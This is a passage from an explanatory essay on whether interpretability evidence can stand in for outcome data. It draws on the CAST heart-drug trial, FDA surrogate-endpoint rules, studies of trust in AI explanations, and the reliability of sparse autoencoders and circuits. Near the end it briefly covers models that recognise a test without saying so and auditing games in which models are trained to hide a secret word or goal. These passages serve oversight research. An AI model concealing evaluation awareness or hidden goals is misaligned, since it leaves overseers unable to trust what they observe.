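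This method is practical when outcomes are scarce. The expected answer can be based on the model's own output, so the user doesn't need to know the right answer to the new question. Unlike an ordinary correctness probe, the method also doesn't need examples of wrong answers to learn from, though it does need some questions that the model is known to have answered correctly.

Huang and colleagues created unfamiliar questions by changing details that shouldn't affect the answer. For one such test per task, the table shows the AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and uses the version of the output probabilities that did best on that test.

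| Task and change | Output probabilities | Probe at the end of the prompt | Probe at the causal location | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Completing sentences, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
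| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten tests with changed questions, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Some of the improvement seems to come from reading the right part of the model. When the researchers moved an ordinary probe to a location they knew affected the answer, its AUROC rose by 0.07 on the first task and 0.20 on the second.

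When the questions were unchanged, ordinary probes did slightly better than counterfactual simulation on three of the five tasks. The mechanism was therefore most useful when conditions changed, as we would expect if the argument for examining mechanisms is right. This is the best evidence for that argument in the research described here.

How many outcomes the method would save depends on the task. If half of a model's answers are right and most are still unchecked, an AUROC of 0.810 on the exam questions would reduce the outcomes needed from 200 to about 144, compared with about 157 using the model's output probabilities. The difference is small, probably because the researchers knew much less about how the model answers exam questions. The only mechanism they had for all of these questions was the way the model handles multiple-choice options. The questions cover subjects from algebra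 to international law, and forecasting questions are at least as varied.

A more basic limitation is that the "causal" features in this study cause the model's answer, not events in the world. In these tasks the input determines the right answer, and the researchers changed only irrelevant details, so a procedure that worked before the change should still work afterwards. Nobody knows such a procedure for forecasting a trade agreement. Counterfactual simulation, like any inspection of a model, also can't detect a change in the world that makes an old procedure stop working.

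Huang and colleagues also found that some steps that strongly influenced the answer were poor predictors of whether it was right. The researchers suggest that the model completes these early steps easily whether or not it later makes a mistake. The same could be true of the pre-eclampsia case. If the model also recognises high blood pressure in cases where its advice is wrong, seeing that step in a graph is no reason to trust the advice.

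### Hypotheses taken from a model

Knowing how a model reached a prediction can be useful even to someone who doesn't trust the model, because it may suggest a claim about the world that researchers can test separately. Goodfire attempted this with Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente for detecting Alzheimer's disease from blood samples. Pleiades has seven billion weights and reads fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood, along with the chemical marks (methylation) on each fragment.

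Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) describes a model for diagnosing Alzheimer's that researchers expected to rely mainly on changes in methylation, which earlier studies had linked to the disease. Probes could read both methylation and fragment length from the model's activations. To find out which affected the diagnosis, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each of its features contributed. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

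The researchers then built a simple classifier that uses only fragment lengths. They calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 most consistently useful. They developed the classifier with data from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 people from a separate group.

| Information used | AUROC in the separate group | 95% confidence interval |
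|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell that released the DNA | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length probably predicts better than chance, but the intervals overlap too much to show that it is more informative than methylation. Measuring a true AUROC of 0.78 to within 0.05 would take about 330 people, half of them with the disease. The classifier's AUROC was close to chance, at 0.51, on people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it isn't just detecting any disease that damages the brain.

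Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect a confounding factor instead of the disease, such as clinics handling patients' blood differently from that of healthy volunteers. The separate group provides only a little protection against this. Goodfire described the work as an early proof of concept and said that tests in larger groups were under way. On its *Life Sciences* page, however, the company calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks). A test on 25 people is too small to support that description.

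Even so, this is a sensible use of internal evidence, because the hypothesis no longer depends on the model. Measurements from new patients will show whether fragment length is a good sign of Alzheimer's, even if the sparse autoencoder gave a misleading picture of Pleiades. The inspection only had to point researchers to one promising idea among thousands. They might have found it anyway, since other scientists already use fragment lengths to look for cancer, but the model gave them a reason to try it first.

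Testing a hypothesis can also be much quicker than waiting to see whether the original prediction comes true. Suppose a model predicts who will develop Alzheimer's within ten years, and inspecting it suggests that it relies on fragment length. Testing whether fragment length predicts the disease would still require outcomes, but researchers wouldn't have to wait ten years for them if they had suitable blood samples from a decade ago and knew which donors had since become ill.

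A claim about a new treatment is harder to test this way, because there are no old samples from people who took it. If a model's predictions about the heart-failure drug seemed to depend on the drug's effect on blood pressure, researchers could measure that effect within weeks. They would then have to judge how well it predicts deaths, and doctors have sometimes been badly wrong about that.

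## Should an explanation count in place of a clinical trial?

In the 1980s, doctors had a good explanation of why certain heart drugs should save lives, and measurements showed that the drugs had the effect the explanation required. But when researchers counted deaths, more than twice as many patients had died on the drugs as on a placebo. Regulators still accept evidence about mechanisms in some circumstances, and their reasons are useful for judging explanations of AI models.

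### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Maloney (1989) recounts in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that earlier studies had found patients with frequent extra beats were more likely to die, even after accounting for differences in how well their hearts pumped. Many survivors died suddenly from an arrhythmia, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Doctors reasoned that extra beats could set off a fatal arrhythmia, so drugs that suppressed the beats should prevent some of these deaths.

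Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both for patients with life-threatening or troublesome arrhythmias, and their manufacturers estimated in 1989 that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them. The Japanese *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* notes that doctors prescribed drugs of this class to suppress extra beats without verified evidence that the drugs reduced sudden deaths.

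CAST, the trial meant to provide that evidence, began in June 1987. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, gives a target of 4,400 patients. The patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with few or no symptoms from them. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking a drug and who was taking a placebo.

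Before assigning patients to groups, the researchers tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those in whom a drug suppressed the extra heartbeats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of 2,309 patients passed this test. The researchers compared encainide and flecainide with placebo in 1,455 of them and tested a third drug, moricizine, in the rest. Everyone who took encainide or flecainide in the main comparison had therefore already shown the response that was supposed to save lives.

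In April 1989, the trial's safety board found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo, after an average of ten months. The researchers stopped testing both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives slightly higher totals from the final analysis, which break down as follows:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
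|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in the two groups, so these less serious problems gave doctors no sign of the danger. In *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, Pratt and Moye call the results especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from an arrhythmia.

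The researchers continued to test moricizine, but changed the rules to enrol patients who were more likely to have serious arrhythmias and so, presumably, to benefit (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who didn't take it. They stopped that trial early too.

CAST found the harm quickly because the harm was large. A trial with about 360 patients in each group will usually detect a rise in deaths from 3.0% to 7.7%. If the drugs had raised deaths only from 3.0% to 3.5%, the researchers would have needed nearly 20,000 patients in each group, and a trial of 4,400 would probably have missed the increase. Doctors might then have kept prescribing the drugs because the explanation was convincing.

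The trial's results also have limits. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts that the deaths justified a warning for heart attack survivors, but argues that doctors then avoided flecainide in patients with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial hadn't studied. Knowing the mechanism can help doctors judge whether outcomes from one group apply to another.

### Why a good measurement can mislead

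The extra beats were a surrogate endpoint, something that researchers measure early in place of the outcome they care about. A drug's total effect on deaths has two parts:

change in deaths = (effect of the drug on the surrogate × effect of the surrogate on deaths) + effect of the drug by other routes

In CAST, doctors had used portable heart monitors to measure the drugs' effect on extra heartbeats. They inferred the effect of extra beats on deaths from the higher death rate among patients who had many of them. But a badly scarred heart could cause both, in which case suppressing the beats might not prevent deaths. Nobody had measured the drugs' other effects.

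In the final results, deaths rose by 4.8 percentage points. If suppressing extra beats prevented one death per 100 patients, the drugs must have caused nearly six per 100 in other ways. The researchers didn't know how at the time. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the excess deaths to scarring and to heart muscle that still had a poor blood supply.

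A surrogate can also lead doctors to reject a good treatment. Maloney points out that beta blockers, another type of heart drug, improved survival in patients with extra beats, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing those beats. Someone who judged the drugs only by a heart monitor could have underrated them.

Explanations taken from AI models have the same two gaps. A model might suggest that the heart-failure drug lowers blood pressure, but confirming that wouldn't show that lowering blood pressure saves lives or that the drug does no serious harm in other ways.

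To find out whether a surrogate is reliable, researchers need trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. A new type of drug may have new side effects, so a surrogate that worked for older drugs can fail for newer ones.

### Approval now, outcomes later

Regulators use surrogates anyway, because patients with serious diseases may not be able to wait. Under American law, the FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if the drug affects a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The agency must also consider how severe and rare the disease is and whether other treatments exist. The company generally has to run a confirmatory trial after approval to show that patients benefit.

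The law firm King & Spalding's summary of the FDA's guidance lists situations in which accelerated approval is appropriate. One is when a small group of patients would be enough to show an effect on the surrogate, but showing an effect on survival would take a much larger study. Accelerated approval is inappropriate when a confirmatory trial won't be feasible. The surrogate therefore lets patients get the drug before the outcomes are known, provided that someone will collect those outcomes later.

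Companies don't always run confirmatory trials as agreed. BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?* describes long delays, failed trials and drugs that companies have had to take off the market since the accelerated approval programme began in 1992. The FDA now expects the confirmatory trial to be under way when it grants approval. According to RAPS's *Accelerated approval*, companies must report on their trials about every 180 days, and the agency can withdraw approval if a trial fails or the company doesn't carry it out.

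The consumer group Public Citizen wants a stricter rule that would let companies use only surrogates validated in published research. That rule would have kept a reduction in extra heartbeats from counting as evidence that a drug saves lives, but it would also exclude any surrogate for a disease in which nobody has yet run the trials needed to validate one.

An organisation that acts on long-range AI forecasts could copy this arrangement by using a forecast provisionally because internal evidence supports it, and naming in advance the early outcomes that would make it stop relying on it. This wouldn't suit irreversible decisions, since withdrawing approval in 2031 doesn't help if the money is gone or the patients have died.

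### Where regulators give mechanisms more weight

In February 2026 the FDA went further for treatments designed for very few patients. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), concerns therapies that correct a known biological cause of a disease, such as gene editing, in cases where a randomised trial isn't feasible. OTS's *FDAs Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies* (2026) quotes what developers have to do:

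- identify an abnormality with a clear connection to the disease
- develop a therapy that acts on that abnormality or on a step close to it
- know how the disease progresses without treatment
- confirm that the therapy reached its target
- show that patients' health improved

CAST would have met the fourth condition, because the researchers confirmed that the drugs suppressed each patient's extra beats. But extra beats were only associated with sudden death, and the FDA's framework is for diseases with a known cause. The framework still requires outcome data, though it can accept data from far fewer people.

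A few patients can be enough to show that a treatment works when the disease follows a predictable course. Suppose that 5% of untreated children with a disease improve within a year. If three children receive a therapy and all improve, the probability of that happening by chance is 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. In CAST, 97% of the placebo patients in the first analysis survived. Three survivors on a drug would have been little evidence that it worked, because three patients on a placebo would all survive about 91% of the time.

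Fierce Biotech's *FDA illuminates new approval pathway for bespoke gene editing therapies* describes the case FDA leaders used as an example. A baby known as KJ had a severe shortage of an enzyme called CPS1, largely because of a single mutation. Doctors knew how the disease usually progresses, and his custom-made treatment had edited 42% of liver cells in mice. The FDA says it will keep collecting safety data on such therapies after approval, and it may withdraw any that prove less safe or effective than they seemed.

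The framework also has a provision that comes close to replacing outcomes with a mechanism. The FDA says that once a trial has shown that an editing therapy works for some mutations in a gene, a well-supported mechanism may justify adding versions for mutations that the trial didn't include. A patient could then receive a version with no outcomes of its own. The case for it would rest on outcomes from closely related versions and evidence that they all work the same way. Jensen (2026) reports in *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies* that in October 2026 the agency proposed a further framework for therapies that benefit different groups of patients with the same disease.

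None of this lowers the legal standard for approval, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances A "Plausible Mechanism" Framework For Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). The law firm also reports that two FDA leaders at the time wanted a single good trial plus confirmatory evidence to become the default for all drugs, including those for common diseases. For the individualised therapies, the firm says, confirmatory evidence may include data on the mechanism. If the FDA accepted such data more widely, companies might be able to avoid a second trial, but they would still have to run the first.

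These rules suggest when a mechanism found in an AI model might justify extending its track record to new predictions. The new predictions would have to closely resemble resolved ones, and researchers would need to show that the model handles both in the same way. Questions about which of two football teams will win next month and next season might qualify, but a forecast of a trade agreement in 2031 has no comparable set of nearly identical cases.

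### Do causal claims need both kinds of evidence?

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes two kinds of evidence. One is evidence that the supposed cause makes a difference to the outcome, usually from comparing groups of people. The other is evidence of a mechanism that links the two. Without a mechanism, the difference in outcomes could come from some hidden difference between the groups. A known mechanism could still have too small an effect to matter, or another mechanism could outweigh it.

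The nineteenth-century doctor Ignaz Semmelweis is a common example. Deaths from childbed fever in his Vienna clinic fell sharply after he made doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution, but many of his colleagues rejected his conclusion. He couldn't give them an explanation they accepted, because germ theory came later. On Russo and Williamson's view, his colleagues had some reason to want more evidence. But women continued to die while his colleagues waited for it, so the case also illustrates the harm that insisting on a mechanism can do.

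Critics object that doctors knew aspirin relieved pain long before anyone knew how. A defender can reply that good trials are also evidence that some mechanism exists, even if nobody can describe it. This reply makes the thesis more plausible but much less demanding, because a strong enough set of trials could then supply both kinds of evidence. Either version of the thesis counts against approving the heart-failure drug on an explanation alone.

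### The case for testing medical AI instead of explaining it

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London applied a similar argument to medical AI. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether doctors need explanations from AI and found that London was one of the two most influential authors. The other was Luciano Floridi, who wanted explainability to become a basic principle of medical ethics for AI. The reviewers found no consensus and no trend towards either side.

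London argues that doctors often don't understand the causes of a disease or how its treatments work, so relying on a model that nobody can explain isn't a radical change. He thinks careful testing is often a better guide to causes than the theories people use to explain the results. He stresses that a less accurate test leads to avoidable illness and death, so a hospital that chooses a model because it's easier to explain may harm its patients.

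CAST supports London's view of theories, but there are several reasonable objections to comparing models with drugs. A pill has the same chemistry in every hospital, whereas a model can behave differently with another scanner or another group of patients. Blackman and Veerapen quote an example from Thailand, where a model for detecting eye disease in diabetics had beaten expert ophthalmologists during its development, but poor lighting in one hospital produced many images that it couldn't grade.

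This example shows that a good test result may not transfer. But a trial in the clinic would have revealed how it lit its rooms, and an explanation of the model probably wouldn't have. Blackman and Veerapen make a similar point about patients who were poorly represented in a model's training data. A doctor can check for this without an explanation of the model's answer, by comparing the patient with a description of the data.

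Another objection is that an accurate prediction doesn't necessarily improve anyone's health, because doctors may ignore it or respond to it badly. This is a good reason to test what happens to patients when doctors use a model, not just whether the model is accurate. For the pneumonia model with the asthma rule, though, an explanation was the better safeguard, because an accuracy test would have missed the problem and patients could have died in a trial.

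Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend reliance on unexplained models with a theory called computational reliabilism. They argue that people can be justified in believing a model's results if the process that produced them is usually right. Signs of such a process include formal checks of the software, tests of whether small changes affect the results, expert knowledge used in building the model, and a history of success and failure. They don't think a reliable result settles what a doctor should do, because treatment also depends on a patient's values.

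This account fits medical imaging well, because a hospital can often check a diagnosis within days. It helps less with predictions whose outcomes take a long time to appear, because they have little history of success or failure. The other signs remain, but the drugs in CAST also had expert knowledge behind them and had passed the tests available before anyone counted deaths. To answer the question here, a reliabilist would have to say how much these signs are worth without a history.

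### What explanations are good for

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, but they say that explanations can't replace trials. Most explanation methods show what a model does with its inputs, and provide evidence about a treatment's effect only if the model is causal. They argue that developers should test every model thoroughly and can decide separately whether it also needs an explanation.

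Developers could use explanations to reject bad models before a trial, while still requiring a trial before any model is used to treat patients. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate models would benefit patients and 80 wouldn't. If a review of explanations rejects half of the useless models and 10% of the useful ones, 58 go on to trials and 18 of these succeed. The success rate rises from 20% to 31% and researchers avoid 42 trials, but they also lose two useful models.

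How well screening works depends on whether reviewers can recognise a bad explanation. Cardiologists reviewing encainide in 1986 would probably have approved it, because its rationale matched what they already believed. Reviewers might also have rejected a model that correctly linked stomach ulcers to bacteria. Screening is safer when reviewers look for specific faults, such as reliance on hospital markings, than when they judge whether the whole explanation sounds right.

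Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanations could be useful for studying a model as a whole, but not for deciding whether to trust its answer about one patient. They favoured thorough testing instead. As Cinà and colleagues describe the problem, a heat map might highlight a kidney on a scan, but a doctor can't tell whether the model recognised a kidney or reacted to something else in the same place, and so has to guess.

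Cinà and colleagues reply that this problem mostly concerns images. If an explanation of a prediction from medical records highlights a patient's weight and blood sugar, a doctor knows what those measurements mean and can more easily catch some mistakes, such as a prediction that relies on a mistyped blood sugar reading. But the doctor still can't tell from the highlighted inputs whether a predicted 30% chance of a complication is right.

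Much of this dispute concerns methods that estimate which inputs influenced an answer. SHAP, for example, divides a prediction among the inputs, and LIME fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour around a single case. Neither has to examine the network's internal steps, and both can misrepresent them. With newer methods, researchers could answer part of the objection about the kidney by suppressing a feature for kidneys, as Lindsey and colleagues did with one for pre-eclampsia.

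Better methods still wouldn't answer London's main argument. In CAST, doctors intervened on the step they cared about and confirmed that it changed in each patient, which is roughly what interpretability researchers try to do inside a model. The theory failed because of what happened between that step and the patients' deaths. Similarly, an explanation of a model can be entirely accurate without showing what happens between the model's computation and the patient's outcome.

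### What regulators ask of medical AI

European law requires both evidence and transparency. Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) summarise the rules in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation. Most AI that helps to diagnose or treat individual patients counts as a medical device and, under the EU's AI Act, as a high-risk system. An independent body must assess its safety and performance before a company can sell it. The Act also requires suitable training data, human oversight and enough transparency for people to understand the system. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

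A company must meet all of these requirements, so a clear explanation doesn't excuse it from showing that its product works. Kourounis and colleagues also want studies of transplant models to report calibration, results in different groups of patients and tests at other hospitals. They note that regulators still approve fixed versions of a model and haven't settled how to deal with models that keep learning after release. A trial of one version may provide little evidence about the version that a hospital uses a year later.

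American law sometimes lets an explanation replace some of the regulator's scrutiny. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain software that advises doctors isn't regulated as a medical device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on them. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. It rests on the assumption that doctors who see the reasons will notice bad advice, which researchers can test.

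### Does an explanation help people trust the right answers?

An explanation can make people trust a model more without making their trust more warranted. Suppose doctors follow a model's advice 60% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. If an explanation raises that rate to 80% in both cases, the doctors trust the model more but are no better at recognising its mistakes. Their trust becomes more warranted only if the explanation widens the gap between how often they follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice.

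*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared the effects of explanations and outcome feedback. In two online experiments, with 800 and 711 participants, people estimated the chance that couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some also saw a SHAP chart of what affected the model's estimates in general or a LIME chart of what affected its estimate for that couple. In half of the conditions, after each revised answer, participants saw what the couple had actually done.

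The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

Someone who starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 80% and settles on 60% has a score of 0.5. Learning the outcomes raised trust by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations raised it by about 0.1 to 0.15, and in three of the four comparisons the increase could have been due to chance. Seeing an explanation and the outcomes together had no extra effect. Neither explanations nor outcomes improved people's accuracy much.

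People responded more to outcomes than to explanations, but they saw at most 11 outcomes before their last estimate, which is far too few to judge a forecaster. The AI was more accurate than the participants on average, so trusting it more was the right decision, but a lucky run from a poor model could have had a similar effect. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online journal, reports that some people stopped trusting the AI after a single mistake. Others relied on it too much, moving past its estimate. For example, someone who began at 25% and saw an AI estimate of 50% might move to 75%, a score of 2.

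Researchers need to show people bad advice as well as good to measure warranted trust. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues did this in a 2023 study in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed the causes of sudden breathing failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. Advice from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

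The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in older patients. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The heat maps should have helped more, because they highlighted areas with no bearing on the diagnosis. They prevented only about a fifth of the loss in accuracy, and that difference could have been due to chance.

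Image heat maps are a weak kind of explanation, so clearer ones might work better. Expertise also seems to matter. Ahn and colleagues describe an earlier study that tested four kinds of explanation. Two of them slightly helped people judge when to trust a model in a more familiar field, but none helped in a field they knew little about. This suggests that explanations may not help people judge claims about new treatments, since nobody has much experience with them.

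More recent work shows why explanations appeal to clinicians. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic while they tried a model that suggests which of four conditions a patient should be treated for. The psychologists liked charts that showed the model's uncertainty and the evidence for and against each suggestion, partly because these resembled their own reasoning. They were willing to use the model for low-risk tasks such as screening before an interview, and wanted ongoing data on its performance. Kelly and colleagues also cite a systematic review in which explanations sometimes raised clinicians' trust, sometimes lowered it and sometimes had no effect.

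Interviews can't show whether the psychologists trusted the right suggestions. Trusting a model because it reasons as you do is sensible if your own reasoning is sound, but it doesn't protect you from a mistake you share with the model. The cardiologists who expected encainide to save lives would have had no objection to a model that reached the same conclusion for the same reasons.

Researchers could study this with old treatment ideas whose trial results are now known. They could show doctors a model's prediction about each treatment, give half the doctors an explanation too, and see which group was better at telling the successes from the failures. The treatments would have to be obscure enough that the doctors didn't already know the results. Detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% correct would require at least 384 independent judgments from each group.

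## How reliable are interpretability findings when nothing can check them?

In CAST, the heart monitors correctly showed that the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, but doctors drew the wrong conclusion from this. Someone who examines the inside of an AI model can't be sure that even the measurement is correct, because the tools for reading activations are new and sometimes give misleading results.

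Evidence from inside a model is most valuable when a question has no known answer, but that is also when mistakes in the evidence are hardest to notice. If the answer is known, a user can score the model against it and has less need to look inside. Suppose a tool's output suggests that a trade forecast for 2031 relies on tariff data and not on the tone of recent headlines. That is reassuring only if the tool wouldn't produce an equally plausible description of a model that relied on headlines. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has used such tools to look for signs that a model recognised a test without mentioning it in its output. There is no known answer to check those results against, and Anthropic mostly hedged about how far to trust them.

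### Explanations of scrambled networks

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested image heat maps by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers. This erased everything the network had learned, so a map that explained the original network should have changed a lot. Two methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, failed this test. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that a method may respond mainly to edges and textures in the image, which stay the same whatever the weights. A map that outlines a bird can therefore look like a good explanation of the answer "bird" even if it has little to do with what the network learned.

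Researchers still use the check, but the result can depend on how they compare the maps. Cosine similarity is a poor guide when all the values in a map are positive and similar in size. For example, (1.0, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.0) have a cosine of 0.98, although the more important part of the image has switched. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests explanations of medical images, one type of map still had a cosine of 0.963 with the original after randomization. But the most important tenth of the image overlapped by only 0.109, compared with about 0.10 by chance. The map seems to fail the check when measured by cosine similarity but pass it when measured by overlap.

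Passing is also only a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can pass and still be uninformative for the user's task.

### Features that change with the random seed

The features a sparse autoencoder learns can depend on the random weights it starts training from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. With about 131,000 features in each autoencoder, only 30% were shared across seeds. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

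More recent work makes this look less alarming. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small and much older model. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Removing the unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. Although the individual unstable features differed between runs, as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space each time.

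The share of stable features also depends on the autoencoder's sparsity setting. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable at a setting of 64, 56% at 128 and almost none at 256. It also shows that measurements from a single run can predict which features are stable, with an AUROC of 0.869. A user can therefore identify many of the unstable features before drawing conclusions from them.

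Changing the training data can cause problems that changing the seed doesn't reveal. Lee and colleagues describe a refusal feature that researchers found using chat conversations, but which didn't carry over to ordinary web text. (They also cite Paulo and Belrose as evidence that features depend on the training data, but that study used the same data throughout.) Similarly, a feature found in a forecaster's answers about next month might mean something else in its answers about 2031.

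### High scores from random networks

Researchers often judge a feature by whether a short description of it predicts when it will be active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the features scored about as well as those from trained models, probably because text itself has plenty of structure. A random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so a feature can respond to that word and get an accurate description.

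Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. They kept a key part of the autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normally trained ones. The scores were 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's behaviour.

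One of the restricted versions was not entirely random and could still learn a good deal. Each feature's direction could move until its cosine with the starting direction fell to 0.8, which is far enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction originally at right angles to it. Even so, a high score on these measures clearly isn't enough to show that a feature is real. Both teams recommend routinely comparing results with random baselines.

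### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

Even when a mechanism reproduces a model's behaviour perfectly, other mechanisms may do so too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough to check every circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and an average of about 536 ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logical steps. They also looked inside the network for two different XOR algorithms, and both matched it perfectly when the researchers intervened on the intermediate steps.

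Larger networks had more of these competing explanations, but networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so it is unclear how serious the problem is for them. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results might not apply to larger models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears should show why.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested the language model GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Researchers who look for circuits must make many choices, such as how to disable a component and how to measure the effect. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of choices that others had used in published software, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed procedure then turned each circuit into a statement that a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Pairs of combinations led to different statements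 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to the model's early layers, and the second most common to its late layers.

Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, two combinations disagreed about which layers were most important 27% of the time. Random circuits would have disagreed 38% of the time, so the methods did find something, but an auditor would need them to agree much more often. The study has a single author and covers one old model and one task.

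*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests, more reassuringly, that different circuits may carry out the same computation. Mahale checked for this and found that the circuits agreed in behaviour barely more than they would by chance. The opposite mistake is also possible. When *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) applied standard methods to a mixture of two tasks that a model handles differently, the methods returned one circuit that scored well but combined both mechanisms.

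Researchers haven't solved these problems, although some are working on methods with guarantees. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to find circuits that stay the same when someone swaps in equivalent examples. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it makes correct predictions. That is reasonable when competing explanations predict the same behaviour in every condition that matters. But if one explanation of a harvest forecaster is that it uses rainfall and another is that it uses newspaper reports, they predict different results when the newspapers close, and the user needs to know which is right.

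### Planting the answer

Researchers can test a tool by building in the property they want it to find. Korznikov and colleagues did this with artificial activations, each made from a handful of 3,200 known features. The sparse autoencoders they tested rebuilt the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of their variation. But in the more realistic of two tests, three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders mostly found the features that occurred most often. They could therefore miss a rare fault, such as a medical model's response to an unusual combination of drugs.

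Artificial activations may differ a lot from those of a real model, so other researchers plant a property in a language model. In an auditing game, they train the model to hide something, such as a secret word or goal, and see whether a tool helps an auditor find it. Karvonen and colleagues report that tools have clearly helped in several such games. However, this training often leaves obvious traces. An auditor can look for the secret word by listing the concepts active when the model starts its reply and picking out any that don't appear in the conversation. This method wouldn't expose a forecaster that relies on the tone of headlines, because the headlines are in its prompt.

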